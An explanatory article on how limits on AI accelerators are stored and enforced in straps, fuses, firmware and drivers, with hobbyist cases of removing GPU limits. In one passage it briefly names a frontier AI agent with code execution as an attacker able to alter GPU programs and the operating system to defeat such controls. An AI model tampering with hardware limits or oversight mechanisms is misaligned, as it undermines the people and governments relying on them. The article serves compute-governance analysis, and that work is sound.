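# Straps, Fuses and Hardware-Locked Limits on AI Chips: Tamper Resistance and What Software Can Override

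## Where a hardware setting is stored and who can change it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia and its competitors sell to data centers. Once the chip leaves the factory, its owner usually controls every program on the machine around it. That is a problem for anyone who wants to limit the chip after the sale, such as an exporting government or a maker that sells the same silicon at two prices. Can they set a limit that the owner's software cannot remove?

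Lawmakers are already drafting rules that depend on where a hardware setting is stored and who can change it. In November 2026 the US Congress was negotiating the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, as part of the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". On its face, that definition covers both a software update and an inspector counting boxes, which are not equally easy to get around. Even among mechanisms inside the machine, how easy one is to get around depends heavily on where the setting is stored.

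### Four places for a setting

An accelerator sits on a circuit board with its power circuitry and connectors, and the board plugs into an ordinary computer, called the host. Firmware is software stored on the device itself that starts the device and runs its internal controllers. The driver is software on the host that other programs use to access the chip. In practice there are more layers than these two. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, the command-line tool administrators use to manage its GPUs, lists separate version numbers for the driver, the GPU board's BIOS, the firmware of an internal controller and the "inforom", a small persistent store of configuration data on the board.

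The most literal place for a setting is the board's wiring. A jumper is a removable conductor that joins two contacts and so selects an option; owners of older PCs set the processor's speed and voltage this way. A resistor between a chip's pin and the supply or ground does the same job less conveniently. Either one holds the pin at a high or low voltage, and the chip takes that level as one bit of configuration. Engineers call such a setting a strap. Texas Instruments leaves the straps that select a processor's start-up mode to whoever builds or uses the board, and advises designers to hardwire them in a finished product only after careful evaluation. Changing a strap takes physical access to the board. No program can move a jumper, but anyone who can open the case can. (Some chips use a soft strap instead, a start-up setting in rewritable memory. That puts the setting back within reach of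 whatever software can write to the memory.)

One-time-programmable (OTP) memory is inside the chip. Each bit can change only once, because programming breaks a tiny connection (a fuse) or creates one (an antifuse). The maker can program the bits at the factory, and after that neither the owner nor the maker has a command that sets them back. In a typical use, described in Intel's manual for the processor system in its Arria 10 chips, one bit determines whether software may change the level of debugging access, but does not itself grant access.

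However, a bit that nobody has programmed yet can still be programmed, so firmware with access to the programming circuit could add to a setting even though it could not take anything away. Designers prevent this by also locking the memory against later writes. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the OTP memory of its open-source security chip describes how a designer can lock a whole partition, with a digest stored beside it to verify the contents afterwards. It also describes how the chip copies some OTP contents into ordinary registers after power-up so that other circuits can read them instantly. The rest of the chip then reads the copy, and the permanence of the original bits does not by itself guarantee that the copy is correct.

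A limit can also be stored in firmware, as a number in a table or a few lines of code, and whoever can install different firmware can change it. On an unprotected device, that means anyone with administrator rights on the host, or anyone with physical access to the board who can rewrite the memory that holds the firmware. Makers guard against this with secure boot, a start-up process that runs only firmware carrying a valid signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed control mechanisms, describes how Nvidia's H100 accelerator verifies its firmware using keys that the maker fuses onto the GPU at manufacture. With secure boot, whoever holds the signing key, usually the maker, can still change the limit. That might suit a government that expects to revise its rules, but the government has to trust the key holder, and the signature check has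 to work.

The driver is the weakest place to store a setting. It runs on the owner's computer under the owner's operating system, so an owner with administrator rights can configure, patch or replace it. Passwords and permissions restrict ordinary users but do very little to stop the owner, who controls them. Some driver settings, however, can be changed only within a set range. According to the NVIDIA manual, changing a GPU's power limit requires root access (full control of the operating system), and the new value must lie between a minimum and a maximum that the tool reports. The command that changes the power limit can't change that range. Many limits similarly combine an adjustable value with a separate bound, and they can be no more secure than the mechanism that enforces the bound.

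### When the chip reads the setting

Chips usually sample a strap once, at power-up, and then ignore it. A reset signal holds the chip idle while the power supply settles. When the signal lifts, the chip copies the voltage on each strap pin into a register and works from the register from then on. In one processor family, the chip samples its configuration pins only once, at release from power-on reset, and a status register afterwards shows the sampled values (Texas Instruments, 2019). In a later processor, the same pins become available for other functions once the chip has latched the levels (Texas Instruments, 2023).

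Moving a jumper on a running machine usually has no effect until the machine restarts. The new setting then holds until the next reset.

Whether a changed strap takes effect can depend on the type of reset. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* covers a root of trust for data-center chips, meaning the fixed code and keys on which later security checks depend. It distinguishes a cold reset, which follows a loss of power, from a warm reset, in which the power stays on. The chip samples some straps as it comes out of a cold reset and others as it comes out of a warm reset, so somebody who moves a jumper and then only reboots may see no change.

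That specification also includes one group of straps that firmware can override. The chip takes their starting value from the wired input, but firmware elsewhere on the chip may overwrite that value until the firmware sets a lock. The value then stays fixed until a cold reset. In such a design the wiring supplies only a default, so an owner who can replace that early firmware can control the setting even without access to the board.

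OpenTitan also departs from the usual pattern by tying strap sampling to the chip's life-cycle state, which records whether the chip is in testing, in development, in normal service or back for repair. According to the *Theory of Operation* for its pin-management circuit, the chip reads the two straps that choose a debugging port continuously in the test and repair states, so a change takes effect while the chip is running. In normal service it samples one of those straps once at boot and ignores the other, along with the straps for factory testing. A strap's effect can therefore depend on a deeper setting, and someone who rewires the board may be changing a pin that the chip no longer reads.

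A setting that takes effect only after a restart is not necessarily a hardware setting. On Nvidia's GPUs, an administrator can turn memory error correction on or off with a command. The change takes effect only at the next reboot, and Nvidia documents it as persistent. Another command sets how many programs may share a GPU, and that change takes effect immediately but reverts at reboot. Software with root access can change both settings.

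### Constants and conditions

All of these places can hold a number. Whether a number is enough depends on the kind of limit.

A capability limit is a fixed ceiling on what a chip can do. One example is a cap on the speed of the links between chips, which matters because training a large model means spreading the work over many accelerators that constantly exchange data. Ansari reports a proposal to hold traffic between chips below 1 gigabyte per second outside a pre-authorized group. The proposal grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers export controls. Because the ceiling is a constant, a fuse or a strap could select it at start-up, and the chip would need no information about the job it was running. The exemption for the authorized group is harder to implement because a constant can't express it. The chip would have to identify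 the chips it is connected to before letting the traffic through.

A fixed limit applies to every workload, so a slow link hampers a climate simulation as much as an AI training run that needs the same traffic. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a cap set at manufacture leaves the chip unable to run frontier AI at all, which doesn't help someone who wants to run frontier AI at full speed and slow it only when something looks wrong. They propose circuits that cut the chip's memory resources during operation when a detector or a trusted authority sends a signal.

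A usage limit is a conditional restriction that depends on the task, the amount of computation done or a current authorization. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each accelerator. In Ansari's description, each block keeps a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls, and the chip stops working properly until a new license arrives.

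A fuse alone could not enforce a usage limit, because the allowance has to go down and later up again, which requires rewritable storage and a circuit that counts. The block must also check the signature on each new license, and it needs a source of random numbers so that nobody can reuse an old license. The only fixed value is the public key for checking signatures, which the design puts in read-only memory that the maker fills during manufacture. Fixed settings are therefore still useful in a usage limit, because the rest of the mechanism depends on that key. But the rest needs protection too, and it has far more parts than a row of fuses.

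### Tampering and access

Proposals in this field often promise "tamper-proof" hardware, but engineers who build secure devices tend to regard that as an aspiration and use narrower terms. A tamper-resistant device is hard to alter. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that somebody altered it, which helps only if somebody inspects it. A tamper-responsive device disables itself or erases its secrets when it detects an intrusion. A device can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, a jumper behind a numbered seal is tamper-evident but hardly tamper-resistant.

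*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "tamper-proof enclosure" around an accelerator and a second processor that can enforce rules on its use. In Ansari's account of the scheme, a physical intrusion triggers a tamper response that wipes the secrets inside and can blow fuses to disable the chip permanently.

How well any setting holds depends on who is attacking it, and the simplest way to sort attackers is by what they can touch.

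Some attackers have only software access, such as a customer renting a machine in the cloud or an intruder working over a network. Ma and Forzani add a frontier AI model running as an agent that can execute code, modify the programs it runs on the GPU and interact with the operating system. With enough privileges, these attackers can change anything in the driver. They can also change the firmware if the signature check is missing or faulty. They cannot change jumpers, and they cannot change settings held in programmed fuses unless firmware can overwrite the value that the chip copied from the fuses.

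An owner who can rework the board can freely change the straps and can rewrite or replace the memory that holds the firmware, though secure boot should still reject firmware without a valid signature. Reworking the board does not change programmed fuses. Much of the security in today's accelerators was designed for a different problem, keeping the customers of a cloud service apart. According to a report by the research institute RAND, which Ansari quotes, the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". An attacker can sometimes get past a security check without opening the chip, by physically disturbing it, for instance through its power supply, so that it makes an error during the check. Ansari considers this technique, called fault injection, feasible against license checks with commercially available equipment.

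A laboratory that can open the chip may probe its circuits or even edit them. Ma and Forzani exclude this threat by assuming that a human attacker may hold the chip but cannot alter what is on it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes the threat is real and treats firmware-based limits as a near-term measure, since a sophisticated physical attack could defeat them at a single point of failure. Its design therefore uses thousands of separate blocks. Attackers of this class range up to states, but Ansari argues that editing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for them. That argument holds only where each chip needs its own attack. If the laboratory can extract from one chip a secret that all the others share, it has to do the expensive work only once.

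## What makers' documents say about straps and fuses at start-up

After power-on, a chip goes through a set sequence. It latches the levels on its strap pins. Boot code built into the chip then reads the fuses and checks the firmware's signature. The firmware writes the control registers, and finally a driver on the host reads the device's identity and determines how to use it. Any of these stages can impose a limit, and a later stage can often change what an earlier one set.

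Makers of AI accelerators publish fairly little about the early stages of start-up. The clearest documents cover cheaper parts, such as Intel's PC chipsets and the microcontrollers (small single-chip computers) that Espressif sells for connected gadgets. These parts aren't used to train large models, but their straps and fuses work on the same principles, and Espressif explains which setting takes precedence when two conflict.

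### Pins, and the fuses that override them

According to Espressif's *ESP32-S3 Series Datasheet*, strap pins help select whether the chip boots from its flash memory (the rewritable memory that holds the firmware) or waits for a program to arrive over a cable. They also help select the flash memory's supply voltage and the debugging connection. The chip reads and stores the pins' levels at a full reset, and nothing can change the stored levels until the chip loses power.

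The ESP32-S3's strap setting is fixed once latched, but the level it latches need not come from a resistor. When the chip serves as an accessory to another processor, that processor can drive the strap pins, and its software then determines the "wired" setting at reset.

Fuses can override the pins. For example, a pin selects the flash voltage while one fuse is blank. Once somebody programs that fuse, the chip ignores the pin and takes the voltage setting from a second fuse.

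The debugging connection has a slightly odder arrangement, with three fuses and one pin:

| Fuses programmed | Effect of the strap pin | Debugging connection |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | USB |
| Selection fuse only | Chooses the connection | USB or dedicated pins |
| One of the two disabling fuses | None | Whichever connection remains |
| Both disabling fuses | None | None |

So on a blank chip the pin does nothing, and it takes a programmed fuse to make the board's wiring matter. Programming both disabling fuses later cuts off debugging for good, whatever the pin or the selection fuse would otherwise choose. Anyone relying on such a setting has to know the state of every fuse above it, and has to lock the blank ones against later programming. (The ESP32-S3 has 4,096 fuse bits, with write protection that the device's maker can configure.)

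Intel's chipsets, which connect a PC's processor to its storage and peripherals, use both wired straps and soft straps (values stored in flash memory). Intel's *Pin Straps*, a page of the 700 Series datasheet, lists seventeen strap pins, which the chipset samples at three different moments during power-up. One of them makes the chipset fetch an alternate block of boot code, and software cannot clear that setting until the computer reboots. But a soft strap sets the size of the block, so the effect of even this wired strap depends on a value in flash memory.

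Soft straps can set capability limits too. Intel uses them to configure the speed of the chipset's link to an auxiliary controller. According to Intel's *SPI0 for Flash*, the soft straps are in the descriptor, a small block at the start of the flash memory that also holds a table of which parts of the computer may read or write each region of the flash. Intel requires the computer's manufacturer to make the descriptor read-only before the machine leaves the factory; otherwise, the soft straps stay writable. The table governs only requests that go through the chipset, so it doesn't protect against someone who can access the flash chip directly.

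### How a fuse changes, and why it can't change back

An electronic fuse, or eFuse, is a very narrow strip of metal or silicon. A circuit on the chip programs it by driving a heavy current through the strip. The moving electrons push atoms along with them, an effect called electromigration, until the strip breaks or its resistance rises sharply.

An antifuse starts as an open circuit, with a thin insulating layer, often an oxide, between two conductors. A high voltage across the layer makes the insulation fail (dielectric breakdown) and forms a permanent conducting path. In both fuses and antifuses, a sensing circuit later measures the resistance and outputs a 0 or a 1.

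The chip has a circuit that can damage the strip or the insulating layer, but none that can repair it. The bits can therefore change in only one direction. This limit comes from the materials, not from a software rule that an attacker could rewrite. However, early fuses made of nickel and chromium tended to grow back after programming, which ruined the memory, so manufacturers replaced them with silicon ones.

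Modern fuse bits still fail occasionally. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, written for the Caliptra root of trust, assumes that a bit is far more likely to stick at 0 than to flip to 1 by itself. It therefore recommends storing three copies of each bit in the fields it covers, and the chip counts the bit as programmed if any copy reads 1.

A fuse only stores a value, so it cannot by itself stop a processor from running a program. Some other circuit or code has to read the value and act on it, and the limit is only as good as that circuit or code. For Espressif's flash voltage, a small logic circuit reads the value and selects a power supply, but most security checks rely on a program.

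### Checking the firmware

That program is usually in read-only memory (ROM). Espressif's *Secure Boot V2* describes the sequence for the ESP32-S3. The ROM code first reads a fuse that records whether secure boot is on. If the fuse is blank, the ROM code continues the boot without checking a signature. If the fuse is programmed, the ROM code verifies the signature on the bootloader, the small program that loads everything else, and aborts the boot if the check fails. The bootloader then verifies the main application at every boot and whenever an update arrives.

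The fuses hold a digest, or short fingerprint, of the public key that the check requires. The key itself comes with the firmware, and the chip uses the digest to confirm that the key is the right one. Storing only the digest saves space, since the key is 3,072 bits long and would fill three quarters of the chip's fuse memory.

Some Espressif chips support up to three signing keys and can permanently revoke each one. A manufacturer that loses control of one key can revoke it and sign with another, but only twice.

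The ROM code and the programmed fuses can't be changed, so any mistakes in them are permanent. The manufacturer can't patch a flaw in the ROM code of chips it has already sold.

The signature on a firmware release stays valid even after someone finds a security flaw in that release. An owner who dislikes a limit in the newest firmware could therefore install an older release that lacks the limit or has a bug that defeats it. Rollback protection prevents this by recording, usually in fuses, the oldest version that the device may run.

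In the CHIPS Alliance scheme, each firmware image carries a security version number, and the fuses hold a minimum. Before the main firmware runs, the ROM code compares the two and rejects any image below the minimum. The minimum can lag behind the newest release. A device may run version 10 while the fuses hold 7, so it can still go back to versions 7 to 9 if the new release has problems.

Fuses can't be used to count in ordinary binary, because a fuse that has been set to 1 can't return to 0. Going from 01 to 10, for example, would require resetting the right-hand bit. Designers instead program one more fuse at each step, so a three-fuse counter goes through 000, 001, 011 and 111. A counter of this kind with *n* fuses allows *n* updates. No other encoding would allow more, because every update must program at least one blank fuse.

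In Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter*, 255 fuses hold a number that would fit in eight ordinary bits. In the CHIPS Alliance scheme, a 32-bit counter can count only to 32, and if a designer must store three copies of each bit in 32 fuses, it can count only to ten. When the counter is full, the device still enforces the last minimum version but can never revoke a later one.

If a government revised a firmware limit on AI chips every quarter, and wanted each revision to block the previous one, it would use up 32 steps of the counter in eight years. That is probably long enough to cover an accelerator's useful life. But ordinary security fixes also use steps from this counter, and could take several in a bad year.

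Microchip lets firmware program the counter, while CHIPS Alliance reserves that job for the ROM code, acting on signed images. The CHIPS Alliance restriction prevents an attacker who takes over the running firmware from raising the minimum so far that the device has nothing it can boot. An increase is permanent even if it was a mistake, so if a release raises the minimum too far, the only fix is to issue another release with a high enough number.

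Espressif's *Rollback and Anti-Rollback* explains that the bootloader makes the comparison, selecting an application only if its version is at least the fused value, and that the fused value goes up once the device has marked the new firmware as valid. This works as long as the bootloader is genuine, so the rollback check depends on secure boot, which depends on the ROM code and another fuse.

One-way bits can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. Caliptra has a fuse that, once programmed, permanently turns off rollback protection, so the device accepts old firmware. CHIPS Alliance says to program this fuse only on development and manufacturing devices, never on production devices, and recommends that the ROM code check the chip's life-cycle state to enforce this. A buyer who hears that a limit "is in fuses" should therefore ask whether the blank state or the programmed state is the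 restricted one.

Resale, at least, causes no trouble. A transfer of ownership doesn't reset Caliptra's minimum version, and the new owner inherits it.

### What the firmware can rewrite

Once the firmware runs, it writes to control registers, memory locations whose values determine how the hardware operates. Some of the values it writes replace ones set by straps, as in Caliptra. According to Espressif's *ESP32 Series Datasheet*, firmware on the older ESP32 can change two strapped settings after boot, a supply voltage and the timing of an interface.

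*Strap Option*, a page from an old datasheet for a PC chip, describes an even weaker limit. Some of the chip's strap bits indicate the speed and type of the memory modules on the board, but the hardware doesn't use them. Software has to read the bits and program the memory controller to match, and the strap doesn't prevent it from programming something else.

Designers can limit this with locks. The ESP32-S3 has registers that control which parts of the chip may access which memory, and firmware can lock them until the processor resets. The strap latches last longer, because only the most thorough of the chip's four levels of reset samples the pins again. After each lesser reset, the early firmware has to lock the registers again before it starts any program that might misuse them.

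Nvidia's older graphics cards show how much firmware can influence a strap. The best public account is envytools' *PSTRAPS*, which open-source developers, not Nvidia, compiled by reverse engineering. One GPU design could be used on many different boards, so board makers used resistors to indicate each board's memory, display outputs and host connection. The earliest chip had five strap bits, and later ones had two or three sets of 31. A few of these bits set small capability limits, such as one that disabled a fast mode of the link to the host.

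From a certain generation on, the card's BIOS (its start-up firmware) also supplied two masks, which the chip combined with the wired value:

effective value = (wired strap AND first mask) OR second mask

AND gives a 1 only where both inputs have a 1. OR gives a 1 where either has one. With four bits, it works like this:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Wired strap | 1010 |
| First mask (AND) | 1100 |
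| Result | 1000 |
| Second mask (OR) | 0001 |
| Effective value | 1001 |

The first mask, applied with AND, clears the third bit, and the second, applied with OR, sets the fourth. The resistors still encode 1010, but the chip behaves as if they encoded 1001. The order matters because applying OR first would give 1000. *The story of the QuForce FX 5800 Ultra*, a 2018 forum post by the hobbyist slivercr, confirms that AND comes first.

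The envytools account differs slightly. In it, the first mask is a selector: where its bit is 1, the result takes the wired value, and where its bit is 0, the result takes the second mask's value. The example comes out as 1001 either way. The two versions disagree only where both masks have a 1 and the wired bit is 0, in which case the OR version gives 1 and the selector gives 0.

On either account, a first mask of 0000 makes the resistors irrelevant, and the effective value is the second mask. A strap's value usually stays fixed until the next reset, but software could change this one on a running card, either by altering the masks or by overriding the wired value directly, and the change took effect at once. Finding every resistor in its proper place would therefore have revealed very little about how the card was behaving. This does not necessarily apply to current accelerators, because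 envytools lists the masks only for chips before GK104, which dates from 2012.

### One chip, several products

In the last step of start-up, the driver reads a device ID, a number that identifies the product. On these older cards, the straps supplied the ID's lowest bits, and an identification register inside the chip repeated them, as envytools documents. slivercr gives the example of a chip that Nvidia sold both as a professional card, the Quadro FX 1000, and as a gaming card, the GeForce FX 5800 Ultra. The two IDs differ in one bit, which owners found they could change.

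The ID matters because software acts on it. NVIDIA's *DCB 4.x Specification*, which covers a table in the card's BIOS, explains that NVIDIA builds its firmware and drivers around each chip's capabilities, and that they choose between code paths while running. If the cheaper product lacks a feature only because the driver took a different path after reading the ID, the hardware for that feature is still there and works.

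Makers can also disable part of the chip itself. A large processor contains many copies of the same core, and manufacturing defects often ruin a few of them. To avoid wasting these chips, the maker tests each one, records the bad cores in fuses, and sells it as a lesser model with fewer active cores. If the maker has too many good chips and buyers want the cheaper model, it can disable working cores as well. The same method can turn off memory channels or links to other chips, which is what interests people who want to limit AI accelerators.

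How well a fuse keeps a core disabled depends on what reads the fuse. Its output may go to a circuit that cuts off the core's clock or power, with no software in between. Or the boot firmware may read the fuse and then write a register that enables the permitted cores, in which case different firmware could enable a different set. The two chips would look identical from the outside, and makers advertise the number of active cores but seldom publish how they disabled the rest. Re-enabling a core would also gain little if the core is defective.

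### What Nvidia documents for the H100

Nvidia's data-center GPUs start up in the same general order. *VBIOS*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how boot firmware on an Nvidia GPU reads the board's BIOS and starts several internal microcontrollers before the host's driver loads. The chip has therefore run a good deal of its own code before the owner's software can do anything.

Most of what Nvidia has published about securing that code concerns confidential computing, a set of features that protect a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the servers. According to Nvidia, the Turing and Ampere chip generations introduced encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection. Hopper, the H100's generation, added an on-chip root of trust and measured boot, in which the chip records fingerprints of what it loads.

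*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a root of trust that uses the fused key to establish the GPU's identity and also verifies the firmware. Once secure boot has loaded the firmware, hardware prevents anyone from modifying it until the next reset. Nvidia says the GPU therefore "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware".

The fused key also makes attestation possible. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, says on its page *Nvidia Hopper H100* that each H100 has its own private key in fuses and that Nvidia certifies the matching public key. According to *Creating the First Confidential GPUs*, a paper by Nvidia engineers (Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues, 2023), the GPU signs a report containing measurements of its own state. A verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia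 issues for every release of the driver and the BIOS, and checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked that GPU's certificate. Measuring everything on the chip would be impractical, so the engineers chose a set of important registers to measure.

Such a report can establish that a particular, genuine H100 is running particular firmware in a particular configuration, but not what the customer is computing. The report also doesn't restrain anyone by itself. In Nvidia's scheme, the customer requests it to decide whether to trust someone else's machine. With an export limit, the machine's owner is the party under suspicion and has no reason to request one. Some outside body would have to demand the report, and there would have to be consequences for a GPU that failed to send it.

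Dhanuskodi and colleagues describe the switch for confidential mode as a bit in rewritable memory on the GPU board, which an administrator can turn on or off and which takes effect after a reset. Nvidia fused the key but left the mode adjustable, which is sensible for a feature meant to serve customers, who may not always want it. A limit that customers want to escape would be poorly protected if it were stored the same way.

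A smaller mismatch concerns measurement. Ansari reports a proposal to adapt the H100's performance counters, which record operations and data traffic, to meter AI work. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables these counters in full confidential mode because they could leak information about a customer's job. A metering scheme built on the existing counters would have to give up that protection or provide it another way.

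Nertney and Mandakolathur are open about the design's limits. The threats in scope include software attacks, firmware rollback and "basic physical attacks", such as inserting a device into a connection to record traffic. "Sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope. The white paper ends with a notice in which Nvidia declines to warrant any functionality or the accuracy of the information. This is standard legal text and doesn't suggest that the design is flawed, but a regulator could not treat the white paper as a guarantee.

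Outsiders have trouble checking the rest. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of the same system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct a picture of how its parts work together.

Makers' documents are good evidence of intended behavior. Espressif has a strong reason to get its table of pins and fuses right, because customers who followed a wrong one would ship broken products. But those customers are trying to make the chip work, while an attacker may disturb it as the ROM code reads the fuse. The code could then misread the fuse, and the guarantee that a programmed bit never reverts to 0 doesn't prevent that. Laboratory tests are needed to find out whether this can happen on a given chip.

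## Graphics cards whose limits were removed

People also attack chips' limits outside laboratories. For more than twenty years, owners of Nvidia's consumer graphics cards have tried to get more out of them than the company sold, and have posted their results on forums. Some of the limits they attacked depended on the card's identity, which resistors on the board helped to set. A later one, which Nvidia introduced in 2021, slowed the card when it mined a particular cryptocurrency.

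### Turning a Quadro into a GeForce

Nvidia sold GeForce cards to gamers and Quadro cards, at much higher prices, to engineers and designers. The two often had the same GPU, so most people who tried a conversion wanted to turn a GeForce into a cheap Quadro. One of the better-documented experiments turned Quadros into GeForces. Reputator, a hobbyist who benchmarks old graphics cards, owned two early Quadros and wanted the equivalent GeForces for comparison.

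Reputator first changed the device ID in software. The card's name changed to GeForce, but the driver's control panel still offered the Quadro options. Reputator then moved a resistor or two on each board, and the driver treated both cards as GeForces, with no mention of Quadro. Reputator concluded that the driver was checking a register on the card that software couldn't alter. This fits envytools' account that a register inside the chip repeats the ID bits that the straps supply.

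Another forum member disagreed, saying that the software method worked with early drivers without modification, and with later ones once the owner had patched out a protection. Reputator hadn't tried the patch, so both may well be right. If so, the resistors were harder to get around than the software setting only because Nvidia's driver checked them, and only until somebody patched the driver.

Reputator also measured what the new identity did for performance, after matching the clock speeds. The figures are frames per second:

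| Test | As a Quadro | As a GeForce |
|---|---|---|
| Quake III, first card | 27.0 | 31.1 |
| Quake III, second card | 71.6 | 81.6 |
| Doom 3, second card | 17.8 | 17.9 |

Quake III ran about 15% faster, and almost nothing else changed. One reply suggested that the driver used higher-quality settings for Quadros in OpenGL, the graphics interface that professional programs rely on. That might be right, though Doom 3 also uses OpenGL and its speed barely changed.

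The conversion did not change the hardware. The second card identified as a GeForce2 Ultra, but its memory ran at a lesser model's speed until Reputator raised the speed by hand. The first card kept its 64 MB of memory, twice what a normal GeForce 256 had.

People who converted GeForces into Quadros reported a similar split. In an old AnandTech forum thread, *converting GeForce to Quadro*, a member who had soldered three cards described excellent results in professional graphics programs and very little benefit in games. The person who started the thread had heard of frame rates rising by up to 40% in games. But another member remembered a website that had published impressive results for the conversion without mentioning that it had also installed a BIOS with higher clock speeds. Hobbyist reports often attribute a real speedup to one change when the owner made two.

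Soldering was also risky. Someone in the same thread had ruined a friend's GeForce during a different modification by pressing slightly too hard with the iron.

According to a guide posted on Warp2Search, soldering was the only way to convert a card until somebody released a patch for the driver. With the patch, owners changed only the driver. The member who had soldered three cards still thought the hardware conversion gave a fuller result, but the patch was free, anyone could copy it, and applying it couldn't snap a component.

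By the GeForce FX generation, owners could also change what the card reported without soldering, by editing the strap masks in its BIOS. slivercr found that this had the same effect as moving resistors, and preferred it because it was easy to reverse. If the ID in the BIOS didn't match the straps, the card wouldn't start properly and the screen stayed blank. But this check gave little protection, because the owner could rewrite the memory that held both the ID and the masks.

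Another member of that forum posted a copy of the BIOS from a Quadro FX 3000. After slivercr sent back an altered version, the card showed up as a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra. Its owner admitted to not understanding how the straps worked. On earlier cards, the same change had required delicate and risky work by hand.

### The GeForce that passed for a Quadro K5000

In 2013 Hackaday covered a newer conversion by a hobbyist called gnif, who wanted to use a GeForce GTX 690 with three monitors. This worked under Windows, but Nvidia's Linux driver allowed it only on the professional equivalent, the Quadro K5000, which cost nearly $800 more. gnif worked out which resistors set the card's identity and changed them so that the card identified as a K5000.

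A comment below the article, apparently by gnif, says the first attempt was to change the card's ID in software. It failed because Nvidia's driver no longer relied on the ID that the card reported to the computer, which software could fake, and instead read the hardware straps directly. The remaining options were to patch the driver or change the straps, and gnif changed the straps with a soldering iron.

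The comments also set out what a K5000's identity did and did not bring with it:

| Property | Did the new identity change it? | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver features reserved for Quadros | Yes | The driver, after reading the straps |
| Clock speeds | No | The card's BIOS |
| Amount of memory | No | The memory chips on the board |
| Error-correcting memory | No | Hardware that the GeForce lacked |

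The clock speeds were no loss, since the GTX 690 already ran faster than the K5000. The lack of error correction did matter to people who run long calculations, and some readers thought the feature was among the main reasons to buy a professional card.

Readers argued over whether Nvidia had cheated anyone. Its defenders said that professionals pay for tested drivers and support, and that gnif had merely made an unsupported card look like a supported one. Critics replied that the feature already worked under Windows on the same card. The defenders have a point, because Nvidia used the resistors to identify a board to its driver, and there is no sign that it meant them to withstand a determined owner. The resistors' failure to stop gnif is therefore weak evidence that a strap designed as a lock would also fail.

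The graphics card cases are stronger evidence about limits that depend on a card's identity. When a card had the hardware for a feature but the driver withheld it, changing the card's ID was enough to enable the feature. If the hardware was missing, someone would have to add it, as people have since done with memory.

### Gaming cards rebuilt with more memory

To run an AI model quickly, a GPU needs to hold the model's parameters in its own memory or split them with other GPUs. Memory capacity is therefore one of the main differences between a gaming card and a more expensive professional or data-center card. In 2024 igor'sLAB reported that Chinese cloud companies were renting out RTX 4090D cards with 48 GB of memory and RTX 4080 Super cards with 32 GB, double the usual amounts. Modders had earlier doubled the RTX 2080 Ti's memory to 22 GB, also for AI.

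An ordinary RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, with chips on only one side of the board. Tom's Hardware describes how a Russian technician, VIK-on, moved the GPU from such a card to a Chinese replacement board that takes memory on both sides. The board cost about $142, and buying the memory brought the total for parts to about $430. Finished 48 GB cards sold in China for around $3,320, while making one at home cost roughly $2,029 if the donor card was bought at its original list price. The work required specialized soldering skills and expensive equipment.

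The card needed modified firmware as well as hardware changes. Tom's Hardware reports that VIK-on installed a leaped version, while HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* reports that the replacement board came with suitable firmware already on it. Both articles retell VIK-on's account, so they aren't independent. Neither establishes whether the firmware carried a valid Nvidia signature or got past the signature check in some other way. If Nvidia had signed it, perhaps for some internal purpose, secure boot would have worked as intended and still allowed the change.

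The 48 GB cards do exist, however. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* covers a finished card that a different Russian YouTuber bought and took apart. It had memory on both sides and sold for the equivalent of about $4,400. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation across Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, found independent repair shops that salvaged parts from dead boards and modified GPUs by hand to hold more memory than Nvidia's versions.

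Reports of an RTX 5090 with its memory tripled from 32 GB to 96 GB are much less reliable. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reported in September 2026 that a Shenzhen company was advertising one for $3,888. This was 35% less than an unmodified card cost in the United States, which is odd given the extra memory. Tom's Hardware found the product technically plausible, since Nvidia already sells a 96 GB card from the same generation.

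That may be the explanation for at least one of these cards. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) covers another supposed 96 GB RTX 5090, which turned up in November inside a complete PC on a Chinese marketplace. According to VIK-on, it is really built on the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Max-Q, a workstation card that leaves the factory with 96 GB. If so, nobody overcame a memory limit, and the card merely has a misleading name. (The sixteen 3 GB memory chips that HardverFokusz.hu lists would add up to only 48 GB, so the board would need as many again on its other side.)

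Chinese factories have also rebuilt RTX 5090s without adding memory. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a manufacturer that moves the GPU and its memory to a slimmer board, which fits in a server better than the bulky gaming card. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarizes an estimate that workshops convert thousands of cards a day, but notes that the estimate relies on leaked footage. Even a tenth of that rate would be well beyond hobby scale.

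The builders of the 48 GB RTX 4090s and the slimmer RTX 5090s moved the original GPU to a new board. This would have removed any limit set by the old board's wiring or memory layout, but not a limit inside the GPU. There is no report that the transplanted chips gained cores or faster links.

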